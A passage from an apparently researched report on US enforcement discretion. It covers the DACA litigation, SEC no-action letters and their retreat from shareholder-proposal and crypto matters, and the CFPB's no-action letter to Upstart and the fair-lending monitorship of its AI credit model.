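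This reasoning was awkward for DACA, because most of its recipients had no route to a visa either. The office disclosed in a footnote that it had approved DACA orally in 2012, on condition that officials judge each application individually. In *Concerns about a Troubling Presidential Precedent and OLC's Review of Its Validity* (University of Virginia School of Law), the immigration scholar David Martin wrote that the opinion raised significant questions about DACA and that parts of the opinion's reasoning were disingenuous. He predicted that Republican presidents would one day cite Obama's actions to undercut regulatory programmes they disliked. In 2020, Attorney General William Barr had the opinion withdrawn so that DHS would be free to reconsider DACA. He did not decide whether the opinion was right.

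### What the duty to execute the laws requires

The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The clause is hard to apply to enforcement discretion, because it imposes a duty but also leaves the President to judge what faithful execution means.

Robert Delahunty and John Yoo read the duty strictly. *Accountability for Nonenforcement* (Velikonja 2018) quotes them as saying that the President must put the laws into effect "without failure" and "exactly". They accept some excuses, such as an unconstitutional statute, a real shortage of resources, or hardship in an individual case. In their view, none of these covered DACA, which exempted a large class of people because the administration disagreed with the law. Yoo is better known for defending broad presidential power, so his objection did not come from a general distrust of the executive.

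Zachary Price, whose work on reliance Rozenshtein drew on in the TikTok case, allows more discretion, accepting that officials may decline to pursue individual cases and may rank offences. But he argues that a president may not, without authority from Congress, "prospectively license statutory violations" or suspend enforcement for a whole category on policy grounds. He bases this on history. English kings once claimed a power to suspend statutes or excuse chosen subjects from them, Parliament ended the practice after the revolution of 1688, and the framers of the Constitution gave the President no such power.

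Adam Cox and Cristina Rodríguez defend the programmes on different grounds from the Justice Department. They argue that Congress in effect delegated to the President the choice of who stays, because it made millions of people deportable but funded the removal of only a small fraction. They therefore see little point in searching the statute for Congress's true priorities, as the Office of Legal Counsel did. They also reject the Office's emphasis on case-by-case decisions. Since someone will exercise the discretion anyway, they would rather have senior officials do so through published rules than leave it to thousands of officers whose reasons nobody sees.

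Other defenders stayed closer to the official argument. Legomsky (2015), a former chief counsel of the immigration service, told the Senate that some 135 immigration law scholars had called the 2014 measures "well within the legal authority of the executive branch" in a letter.

Price disagrees with Cox and Rodríguez about whether a general rule makes non-enforcement better or worse. Price thinks a rule that tells a whole class in advance that it may break the law comes close to repealing that law. Cox and Rodríguez think the same rule makes officials treat like cases alike and lets voters see what those officials are doing. Their argument is strong for immigration, where the budget falls far short of what full enforcement would require. It would be much weaker for the TikTok suspension, because the Justice Department could have afforded to sue a handful of companies.

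The courts have not settled whether deferred action violates the president's constitutional duty to faithfully execute the laws. They decided the DACA and DAPA cases under the immigration statutes and the Administrative Procedure Act. According to the Justice Action Center, an advocacy group that tracks the litigation, the trial judge in the Texas case against DACA never ruled on the faithful execution claim.

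### *Texas v. United States*: when a policy becomes a rule

Texas and 25 other states sued to stop DAPA and the expansion of DACA before either could begin. In February 2015 a federal judge in Texas, Andrew Hanen, blocked both. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld his order in November by two votes to one.

The states first had to show that the policy harmed them. Texas relied on the cost of issuing driving licences. It lost at least $130.89 on each one, and at least 500,000 people in the state might become eligible. The government replied that Texas could stop subsidising licences. The court held that pressure on Texas to change its law was also an injury.

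The government then argued that, under *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts could not review a decision not to enforce. The Fifth Circuit accepted that DHS could choose not to deport people, but held that *Chaney* did not bar review of DAPA because the program would also confer lawful presence and make people eligible for benefits that Congress had otherwise withheld.

DAPA failed for two reasons. The court concluded from the DACA refusal figures that officials would have little real discretion, so the policy was a binding rule that DHS should have published in draft for comment. It also found that DAPA conflicted with the immigration statute, which sets demanding conditions for a parent to gain lawful status through a child. The majority thought Family Fairness did not help the government because it had filled a gap in a legalisation law that Congress had recently passed. Judge Carolyn King dissented,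 arguing that it was wrong to assume officials would ignore their written instructions in a programme that had not started.

The Supreme Court took the case and also asked the parties to address the duty of faithful execution. Justice Scalia died before the argument, and in June 2016 the remaining justices split four to four. The tie left the Fifth Circuit's ruling in place but set no national precedent.

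The states did not challenge the priority memo issued on the same day, and the court's order left DHS free to rank its cases. An agency that only tells its staff which cases to pursue first therefore faces much less legal risk than one that also sets up an application process and grants benefits. An agency that does both should at least seek public comment first, although the second half of the ruling means that comment alone might not have saved DAPA. In 2026 Congress's auditor drew on immigration precedents of this kind when it considered the unenforced chip export rule.

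### *DHS v. Regents*: ending a programme people relied on

In September 2017 the first Trump administration announced that it would wind down DACA, arguing that the programme was unlawful. About 700,000 people had DACA status at the time. Recipients, universities and states sued, and in June 2020 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that DHS had ended the programme improperly.

The government argued that if courts cannot review a decision not to enforce, they cannot review a decision to resume enforcement either. Chief Justice Roberts did not need to decide this, because DACA was more than a policy of non-enforcement. DHS had created a standard procedure for granting relief, and the relief came with benefits such as work permits, so courts could review the decision to end the programme.

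Roberts then found two faults in how DHS had acted. The attorney general had advised that the benefits were illegal, but DHS ended the protection from deportation as well, without considering whether to keep it. It also failed to consider how far people had relied on DACA. The challengers said that recipients had started degrees, careers and businesses, bought homes, and had 200,000 children who were citizens. They estimated that removing recipients from the lawful workforce would cost $215 billion in economic activity over ten years. The government objected that DHS had always said DACA created no rights and lasted only two years at a time. Roberts answered that DHS could give this reliance little weight but could not ignore it, and that it might have considered a longer wind-down.

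Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Alito and Gorsuch, thought that DACA had been illegal from the start and that DHS needed no other reason to end it. On that view, the majority made an unlawful policy harder to end than it had been to adopt.

All the parties in *Regents* agreed that DHS could end DACA, and the Court did not decide whether the program was lawful. The ruling gave recipients a right to a reasoned decision, which is more than cannabis companies had when Sessions withdrew the marijuana memos. Those memos offered no application process or benefits. The Court left open whether judges can review the withdrawal of a policy that only promises not to enforce, so a firm that holds only such a promise cannot safely rely on *Regents*.

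### *United States v. Texas*: who can demand more enforcement

In September 2021 the Biden administration issued new priorities that directed officers towards suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent border crossers. Texas and Louisiana argued that the priorities broke the law, because Congress had said the department "shall" arrest a much wider group. They said they would have to pay to imprison and provide services for people whom federal officers should have detained. Judge Drew Tipton agreed and set the guidelines aside nationwide.

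In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Texas* (2023), eight justices held that the states had no standing, meaning no injury that federal courts can remedy. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, relied on the principle that nobody has a legally protected interest in someone else's prosecution. He also made much the same points about coercion and scarce resources as *Heckler v. Chaney*. He noted that Congress had used the word "shall" for decades, and that no administration had ever had the resources to arrest everyone the law covered. Ray (2023), in *United States v. Texas, Explained*, attributes the result to this tradition of deference to the executive.

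Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett reached the same result on the narrower ground that the courts could give the states no useful remedy, partly because another statute bars lower courts from ordering changes to immigration enforcement. Justice Alito dissented alone. He thought the trial court's finding that the guidelines cost Texas money was enough under settled law to let the state sue. He also objected that the ruling left Congress with only blunt measures, such as withholding funds or impeachment, against a president who disobeyed a statute.

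Kavanaugh listed five situations in which a court might still hear a challenge:

- someone claims that the government chose whom to prosecute on a discriminatory basis
- Congress has expressly given people a right to sue over the failure to enforce
- the executive has wholly abandoned its duty to arrest or prosecute
- a policy combines enforcement priorities with legal benefits or legal status
- the dispute concerns the continued detention of people whom the government has already arrested

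The Court did not say that any such challenge would succeed, but the list makes it fairly clear that an agency can protect a priority memo by continuing some enforcement and attaching no benefits. The Court also decided only who may sue, not whether the guidelines were lawful, so a memo may break the statute even if nobody can challenge it.

Velikonja pointed out in 2018 that the law on non-enforcement favours well-connected defendants. Courts can most easily review a categorical policy that an agency has announced, and an agency has to announce a policy meant to reach millions of immigrants. But it can privately tell a small group of companies that enforcement has slackened, which leaves judges with nothing to review. She therefore wants agencies to give public reasons for any large shift in enforcement, even where no court could act on those reasons.

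### DACA in late 2026

DACA has survived, but with a weaker legal basis than its recipients had hoped for. Texas and other states sued in 2018 to end it. Judge Hanen ruled for them in 2021 and barred new grants, but let existing recipients renew. The Biden administration then fixed the procedural defect by reissuing DACA as a formal regulation after public comment, but Hanen held in 2023 that the new rule still conflicted with the immigration statute.

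The Fifth Circuit largely agreed in January 2025, but it held that DHS may keep the protection from deportation, though it may not grant work permits. It also limited its order to Texas, the only state that had shown an injury. The federal government had argued that Texas could no longer sue after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision, but the Fifth Circuit held that the decision had not clearly overruled the circuit's own precedent. Citing "the immense reliance interests that DACA has created", the court let current recipients everywhere continue to renew for the time being. Nobody took the case to the Supreme Court, according to ILRC (2025), a legal resource centre for immigrants.

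Hanen still had to put the ruling into effect. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Justice Department had proposed reopening DACA to new applicants, but without work permits for those in Texas. A recipient who moved to Texas could lose an existing permit. Recipients were still waiting for his order in February 2026. In May, Axios' *Trump abandons Dreamers despite past sympathy* (2026) still described the loss of permits in Texas as a prospect. About 80,000 of the roughly 500,000 recipients live in Texas.

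The promise not to deport has also weakened. In April, the Board of Immigration Appeals, a Justice Department tribunal, held in *Matter of Catalina Santiago-Santiago* (2026) that a judge may not end deportation proceedings solely because someone has DACA, without considering the government's reasons for objecting. Arthur (2026) says in *BIA Issues (Unique and Complicated) DACA Order* that the board was only applying a Biden-era rule. In a June letter from Senator Kelly's office (2026), senators asked how the decision fit with the Fifth Circuit's choice to preserve the protection from deportation. Between January and November 2025, DHS detained 261 DACA recipients and deported 86. It said 241 of those detained had a criminal history.

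Most recipients are more likely to lose protection through delayed renewals. Axios reported that renewals, which once took about two months, were taking up to six. By October the median wait was seven months, according to CBS News' *DACA renewal applications face record delays, costing some their jobs*. The government attributed the delays to closer screening. A recipient whose status expires before renewal can no longer work legally. *Texas DACA recipients fearful as protected status expires* (Santos Cid, 2026) describes a 26-year-old nurse near Austin who has held DACA for ten years, bought a small farm with her husband, and now fears losing it all.

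If the administration formally ended DACA, it would have to explain its decision and address recipients' reliance on the program, as *Regents* requires. By processing renewals slowly, it can withdraw much of the protection without making a formal decision that it would have to justify. Applicants can sue over unreasonable delay, but they would be asking the court to make the agency decide sooner, and the agency could still refuse to renew.

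## Securities: no-action letters and the retreat from crypto cases

Companies have long asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, for no-action letters. These requests resemble DACA applications, in which individuals asked the government to promise not to act against them. In late 2025 the staff stopped giving substantive answers to most requests about shareholder votes, including votes about AI. They also began writing no-action letters for crypto companies, which the SEC had until then dealt with mainly in court.

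### What a letter promises

A company that is unsure whether a plan would break the securities laws can write to the SEC, usually through its lawyers, describing the plan in detail and arguing that the law allows it. If the staff grant the request, they reply with a no-action letter, which says that on those facts they would not recommend enforcement action to the Commission. According to the SEC's investor guide *No-Action Letters*, the staff sometimes let other companies rely on a letter if their circumstances are substantially similar, and may change their position later. The DeFi Education Fund, a crypto advocacy group, warns that even a minor departure from the facts can void the protection. The consumer finance bureau's letters, including one to an AI lender, differ in form and effect.

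For its first 35 years or so, the SEC generally kept no-action letters private. Its rules now require the staff to publish the request and the reply, though an applicant can ask for up to 120 days of confidentiality. A firm that never requested a letter can therefore study a competitor's and design its own plan to match. The firm takes more risk than the competitor did, because no official has compared its facts with those in the letter.

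A no-action letter expresses only the SEC staff's view, so the commissioners can still sue. Courts and private plaintiffs can also ignore it. In 2014 Wal-Mart omitted from its ballot a shareholder proposal about its sale of products such as high-capacity guns, after the staff said they would not object. The shareholder, a New York church, sued anyway, and a federal judge in Delaware agreed to hear the claim, as *Should Judicial Deference To The SEC Be Strong, Weak or Non-Existent?* (2014) describes. The church won at first, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2015 based on its own reading of the rule.

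Few people go to that expense, and most treat the staff's answer as final. Nagy (1998), in *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters*, found that many courts also accepted the staff's interpretations as definitive without analysing the law themselves, and argued that courts should not do so.

A letter may also give its holder some protection if the agency suddenly changes its position. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* discusses PredictIt, a political betting market that operated under a no-action letter from staff at another agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The staff withdrew the letter in 2022 with little explanation. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit held that courts could review the withdrawal and that it was probably arbitrary. The Supreme Court had avoided a similar question in *Regents*, so firms outside the Fifth Circuit cannot count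 on the same result.

### Secret law or useful lore

At a symposium in the late 1960s, the law professor Kenneth Davis called the SEC's unpublished no-action letters secret law and "an abomination". The SEC's chairman, Manuel Cohen, answered that a letter might be "lore" but was not law. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, retells the exchange in *SECret Garden* (Peirce, 2019). She thinks Cohen was right about the letters' legal status but that Davis may have been right about the practice.

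She worries most about the advice that the staff still do not publish. She had heard of examiners who judged firms against draft letters and notes of telephone calls. A firm cannot appeal such advice, and may not know of it unless it hires the right lawyers. At an SEC conference five years later, she said that some guidance existed only in "the high-priced whispers of a select few attorneys or auditors" (SEC, 2024).

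Some objections remain even when no-action letters are published. *The Underground Rulification of the Ordinary* (2016) argues that letters on shareholder proposals turned a flexible standard into rules, although SEC staff gave few reasons and the losing side could seldom appeal. *Suing the SEC* (2026) lists the agency's heavy use of safe harbours, informal rules and conditional discretion among the sources of its power, and cites scholars who expect the agency to favour the groups that lobby most effectively.

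Peirce defends the published letters. She argues that rules written decades ago have to cover products nobody had imagined, and that the full Commission is too slow to settle every question about them. She adds that published replies help the staff treat similar firms alike and show where a rule works badly. Practitioners valued the finality of the staff's decisions. Gerber and Gim (2026), in *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season*, recall that companies, investors and the firms that advise investors on voting all accepted the staff's decisions on shareholder proposals, even when they disagreed.

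### AI on the ballot

Before its annual meeting, a public company sends shareholders a ballot and supporting documents. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held enough stock for long enough can require the company to include a proposal, which is usually only advisory. The company can exclude the proposal on certain grounds, such as that it concerns the company's "ordinary business" or tries to micromanage the company. The company must notify the SEC first, and companies customarily also asked the SEC's staff to agree.

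The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of labour unions, used this rule to raise AI with Apple and Disney. Its pension trust asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted, and asked Disney to report on its board's oversight of AI. Both companies argued that these were matters of ordinary business. On 3 January 2024 the staff refused to let either company exclude the proposal, reasoning that both proposals went beyond ordinary business and did not micromanage, according to *Apple, Disney may not exclude AI* (2024). The Star's *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024) reports that the federation had AI proposals pending at four other technology companies, so the two letters strengthened its position there too. Apple's shareholders rejected the proposal in February, but more than a third of the votes were in favour.

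The staff applied the test behind those letters for another 13 months, considering whether a proposal raised issues with "broad societal impact". Under new guidance issued in February 2025, they considered instead how much an issue mattered to the particular company (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Lewis and Foda (2025), in *Beyond the Pendulum*, describe this as a swing back towards positions common between 2017 and 2020. The rule's wording had not changed, but a shareholder seeking a vote on AI now needed a stronger case at a supermarket chain than at a software company.

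### What companies did without the staff's answer

On 17 November 2025, the staff announced that they would not answer no-action requests for the season from October 2025 to September 2026, unless a company argued that a proposal was improper under state law. They cited a backlog from the government shutdown and the large body of guidance. A company could still obtain a letter by giving "an unqualified representation" that it had a reasonable basis to exclude the proposal. The staff would then reply that they did not object, without examining the basis. Gerber and Gim found that companies took up this offer in about 95% of notices.

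Figures in *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review* (Morrison, 2026) show that companies were more cautious about excluding shareholder proposals than some investors had feared. Those investors thought companies would now exclude almost all of them.

| July to June | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 864 | 726 |
| Exclusion requests | 355 | 227 |
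| Proposals excluded | 192 | 174 |
| Share of proposals excluded | 22% | 24% |

Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff (2026), in *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions*, found a steeper fall in exclusion notices (48.5%), partly because they left out notices that were withdrawn or filed before the announcement. By their count, the number of proposals that went to a vote fell by only 12.4%. According to Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said that none of the "dire predictions" had come true.

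Companies that tried to exclude proposals, however, succeeded more often. Morrison's figures imply that about three quarters of requests ended in exclusion, up from just over half. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that Amazon sought to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, four of which still went to a vote, and seven in 2026, none of which did. It also reports that the number of AI proposals voted on at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time. Average support for them fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. Gerber and Gim think companies often decided that excluding a proposal they expected to fail was not worth the risk, and let shareholders vote on it.

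The main legal risk was now a lawsuit by the shareholder. Six shareholders sued in the 2026 season. AT&T, PepsiCo and Axon settled quickly. New York State's pension fund won an order that made BJ's Wholesale Club include a proposal on deforestation, while judges refused similar orders against UnitedHealth and Chubb. Companies responded by being selective about whose proposals they excluded. Holt and colleagues found that the share of exclusion notices aimed at pension funds, asset managers and mission-driven investors fell by more than half, while John Chevedden, an individual shareholder, wrote about 45% of the excluded proposals in Gerber and Gim's count. Shareholders also struggled with new issues that lacked a clear precedent, according to Mondaq's *Shareholder Rights Group Report Recaps 2026 Shareholder Proposal Season*. The staff's 2024 letters had provided one for AI.

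Investors had often lost under the old process. In 2024, SEC staff granted more than two-thirds of companies' no-action requests, according to *Shareholder Proposal No-Action Requests in the 2024 Proxy Season* (Gerber, 2024). Even so, the Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) urged the agency to restore that process. In March 2026, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, and the shareholder group As You Sow sued the SEC. They argued that the announcement was a new rule that required public comment, one of the arguments that had defeated DAPA.

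The SEC went further while that case was pending. In its *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026), published on 14 August, the staff ended all replies, including the letters of no objection, to concentrate on reviewing company filings. In *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, Keel, May and colleagues (2026) expect little practical change because those letters had involved no legal review. Companies must still file their reasons at least 80 days before they file their final proxy documents.

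In September the Commission proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, argues that Congress never gave the SEC authority to decide what shareholders may vote on, and that states should decide this instead. Better Markets, an investor advocacy group, replied that decades of court rulings support the rule (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Investor advocates say SEC ignores courts in move to end shareholder votes*, 2026). The staff had ended their replies with immediate effect, but the Commission must consider public comments before it can repeal the rule. A later Commission would need a new rulemaking to restore the rule, whereas the staff could resume their letters at any time.

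### Crypto: from lawsuits to letters

Anyone who sells securities to the public must generally register them with the SEC and disclose information about them. Whether a crypto token is a security usually depends on a test the Supreme Court set in 1946. A token meets the test if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, believed most tokens met this test. Under him, the agency sued the largest crypto trading platforms for operating without registration.

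The industry called this "regulation by enforcement" and complained that the SEC had never written rules suited to tokens, so companies had to work out their duties from lawsuits against others. The concern was older than Gensler's tenure. In another speech, Peirce (2019) said that, before approving any enforcement case, she considered whether it "would constitute rulemaking by enforcement". Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, asked the SEC for rules in 2022. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 and refused the request that December. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal, but did not order it to write rules.

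The SEC had a reasonable defense for regulating crypto through individual cases. Congress defined securities broadly to catch new schemes, and the Supreme Court held in 1947, in a case involving the SEC, that an agency may develop policy case by case. In March 2024, a judge let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase proceed. But in 2023, two judges in the same New York courthouse had disagreed about whether it mattered that buyers bought tokens on an exchange instead of directly from the issuer, so a company could reasonably say that it did not know the law.

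After President Trump took office, the SEC put Peirce in charge of a crypto task force and began to drop cases. It dismissed its suits against Coinbase in February 2025, Kraken in March and Binance in May, and closed several investigations. It told the court in the Coinbase case that it was dismissing the suit to help reform its approach to crypto, not because of any view about the merits.

The Coinbase dismissal was with prejudice, so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. This gives Coinbase firmer protection for its past conduct than the attorney general's letters gave the TikTok companies. The dismissal does not cover new conduct or bind other enforcers. Oregon's attorney general sued Coinbase in April 2025, arguing that states had to fill the gap federal regulators had left. The dropped cases reversed policy without settling what the law required, so Coinbase's competitors gained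 only a lower probability of a federal suit, which the next chairman could raise again.

The new no-action letters gave more certainty, but to fewer firms. In September 2025 the staff told DoubleZero, whose network pays people in tokens for supplying fibre-optic capacity, that it could distribute those tokens as described without registering them. The next day the staff allowed investment advisers and funds to keep crypto assets with certain state-chartered trust companies. Any adviser or fund that met the conditions could rely on the second letter, which made it close to a safe harbour. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected that the staff were loosening the custody rules without public comment. The Commission has since proposed its own crypto custody rules, with comments open until 7 December 2026, according to PRIA's *Regulation 14A Extended for Shareholder Voting Info*.

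In March 2026 the Commission also published an interpretation that sorted crypto assets into categories and treated most as outside the definition of a security. Because the commissioners issued it themselves, it carries more weight than a staff letter, but a later Commission could replace it without public comment and courts need not accept it. Congress has gone furthest, though only for stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a fixed value. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 excludes approved issuers' stablecoins from the definition of a security, by January 2027 at the latest, and those issuers will then no longer depend on the SEC choosing not to treat their stablecoins as securities.

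### False claims about AI

The SEC continued to pursue companies that lie to investors about AI even as it retreated from crypto cases. In March 2024, under Gensler, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In February 2025 the new leadership replaced the agency's crypto enforcement unit with one for cyber and emerging technologies, and listed fraud involving AI among its priorities. That April the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors were doing the work by hand. Federal prosecutors also brought criminal charges against him. Neither administration needed a rule about AI for these cases, because the existing ban on deceiving investors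 covered the conduct.

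## Upstart: a no-action letter for an AI lending model

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a no-action letter for an AI system itself, whereas the SEC staff's letters on AI concerned whether shareholders could vote on it. The CFPB's letter went to Upstart, a California company whose software helps banks decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. When Nielson surveyed federal agencies, the bureau's no-action letters had been used only once, by Upstart. From September 2017 until June 2022, the company held first that letter and then a second one. It gave up the protection so that it could change its model without waiting for the bureau's review.

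### The model and the law it might have broken

Lenders usually judge applicants by their credit history, which works badly for people who have little of it. Upstart launched its platform in 2014 to also use information such as education and employment. In its 2020 application to the bureau, Upstart said its model used more than 800 variables and had been trained on more than nine million repayment events. Separate parts of the model estimate the chance that a borrower will default and the chance that they will repay early, which costs investors interest. The model combines the two estimates to set an interest rate, and rejects the applicant if that rate is above the bank's limit. The banks share one model, so each loan improves the predictions for all of them.

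The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age, national origin and several other characteristics. A model can break it in two ways, as the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax explains in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021). Disparate treatment means using a protected characteristic, or a close proxy for one, to make the decision. A borrower's neighbourhood can be a proxy for race, because American housing is so segregated. Disparate impact needs no intention to discriminate, and lawyers test for it in three steps:

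1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, would a less discriminatory alternative still serve that need?

If such an alternative exists, using the original model is unlawful.

Upstart had reason to worry about its education variables because in 2014 another federal regulator found that the student lender Sallie Mae broke the Act by using the average default rates of applicants' colleges. Upstart also complained that regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests but had never said what results from an AI model would be unlawful.

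### What each side gave

The CFPB (2017) told Upstart that Bureau staff had "no present intention" to recommend action against it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over the model it had described. The letter lasted three years and applied only to Upstart. Staff could revoke it at any time, and they wrote that they did not expect any court or other agency to defer to it. They also declined to say whether the model was lawful.

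In return, Upstart agreed to a confidential compliance plan and sent the bureau test results every quarter. The second letter, issued in November 2020, was due to run until November 2023. Under a policy revised in 2019, the bureau now promised that the agency itself would not act, a firmer commitment than the earlier statement of what its staff intended. It also set stricter conditions, requiring Upstart to document its model, test variables for their effect on different groups, look for less discriminatory alternatives, and notify the bureau before making significant changes.

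### More loans for everyone, and a persistent gap

In August 2019 the bureau published some of Upstart's results in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one, which used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Applicants with credit scores from 620 to 660, just below what lenders consider prime, were approved about twice as often. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and gender group that Upstart tested. The comparison showed no disparities that required further analysis under the compliance plan.

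Upstart designed the benchmark and ran the tests, and the bureau did not repeat them. The figures are therefore the company's own, although it produced them under a plan the bureau had agreed to.

In February 2020, while the first letter was still in force, an advocacy group called the Student Borrower Protection Center published a test of Upstart's model. The group had requested quotes on a $30,000 loan for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that about half of the price differences came from changes in its model and in the test applicant's credit report during the experiment. It also told senators that it sorted colleges mainly by their students' average admission test scores, which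 put more than 95% of historically Black institutions in the bottom half of its ranking.

The bureau's letter could not protect Upstart from this pressure. Upstart stopped using the test scores and instead grouped colleges by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment so that minority-serving colleges ranked equally with others on average. On 1 December 2020, the day after the bureau issued the second letter, Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax monitor its lending.

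The monitor, Relman Colfax, divided the approval rate for each protected group by the rate for a comparison group, and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), it reported that the ratio for Black applicants, compared with non-Hispanic white applicants, was below 0.90 in the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022. It had found the same in early 2021. It withheld many of the detailed results to protect Upstart's confidential information, so the size of the gap is not public.

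The monitor found no evidence that individual variables acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, but its method could not detect proxies the model might create by combining variables. It also found some differences in interest rates, all below its threshold. Upstart told American Banker that its model approved 43% more Black borrowers than traditional credit scoring (*Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*).

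These results are consistent because they come from different comparisons. Upstart compared applicants' outcomes under its model with their outcomes under a traditional one, while the monitor compared Black with white applicants under Upstart's model alone. Suppose a traditional model approves 50 of every 100 white applicants and 40 of every 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. A new model that approves 27% more of each group approves about 64 white and 51 Black applicants. Both groups gain, but the ratio is still 0.80. If approvals instead rose by 29% for white applicants and 23% for Black applicants, which would fit the range the bureau published, the ratio would fall to 0.76 even though both groups had gained.

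Upstart's comparison is more useful to a borrower whose only other option is a traditional lender. But the monitor's comparison fits the law better, because improving on a traditional model does not excuse a lender that could have used a less discriminatory one. The disparity did not prove a violation. Relman Colfax noted that credit models often show a disparity for at least one group, and treated this one as a reason to look for alternatives.

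### How much accuracy a fairer model may lose

Relman Colfax then built alternative versions of the core of Upstart's model. Two of them show the choice the company faced:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Milder alternative | Stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improves | Improves to at least 0.90 |
| Increase in prediction error, on Upstart's measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
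| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Upstart would have collected more in fees under either alternative, because more people would have borrowed. The banks and investors, whose money Upstart depends on, would have borne the direct cost. The profit estimates also assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which the monitor knew was false.

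The monitor favoured the milder alternative. It reasoned that nobody can know a model's accuracy exactly, and estimated that the existing model's error could plausibly be up to 10 points worse than measured. An alternative within that range might do just as well in practice. In a separate experiment, a fairer model that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to train it was only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This evidence was encouraging but imperfect, because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the fairer model's variables.

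Upstart thought the monitor was comparing the wrong things and preferred to measure the difference between the two models directly, along with the uncertainty in that difference. It argued that the monitor's approach would make Upstart's predictions unacceptably less accurate. The monitor answered that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to affect the business. It also warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, because the existing model was built to score well on that measure.

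Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished this analysis, so the monitor asked it to apply the method to future versions instead of adopting the milder alternative. Upstart refused, although it had agreed in 2020 to adopt the monitor's recommendations. It accepted nearly all the others, including the 0.90 threshold. Upstart proposed a programme of cheaper loans for disadvantaged groups, but the monitor and the advocates declined to endorse it. In June 2026 the bureau rescinded its 2020 guidance on such programmes (Lee, 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*).

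The monitorship ended in deadlock with a final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The report's title page and the parties' joint announcement, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), both give the date as 27 March 2024. The bureau later dated the report correctly to March 2024 in one footnote but wrongly to March 2023 in another.

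In the final report, Relman Colfax conceded that a court might accept Upstart's standard, and both sides asked regulators for clearer guidance. Upstart had sought its letters because the law was unclear on such questions. The letters protected it from one regulator, the bureau, for almost five years, but they did not settle the question because the bureau never used them to interpret the law.

### Why Upstart gave up the letter

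On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The bureau said it needed time to evaluate them. Upstart then asked to shorten the letter's term from three years to 18 months, so that it would expire on 30 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). The bureau treated this as a request to end the letter, which it did on 8 June.

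Upstart said it needed to keep its risk models accurate while the economy was changing quickly. It also cited the bureau's changing priorities (Manas, 2022, *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request*). By then the bureau had new leadership, and a month earlier it had closed the office that ran the letter programme, so the letter may have seemed less valuable and more inconvenient.

A no-action letter covers the facts that the applicant described, but a lending model may soon change. Upstart had released nine major versions in about six years. At that rate, a three-year letter would span four or five versions. A regulator can either review each version, which slows the company down, or let the letter cover models it has never examined. The monitor had the same trouble, even with access to Upstart's data and two outside teams of specialists.

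A regulator could address this by tying the letter to a testing procedure that the company must run on every version of its model, much as the monitor eventually recommended. The regulator would then have to check only the procedure and the results. But it would first have to decide how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model, which the bureau had not done.

### The advantage of being the only one

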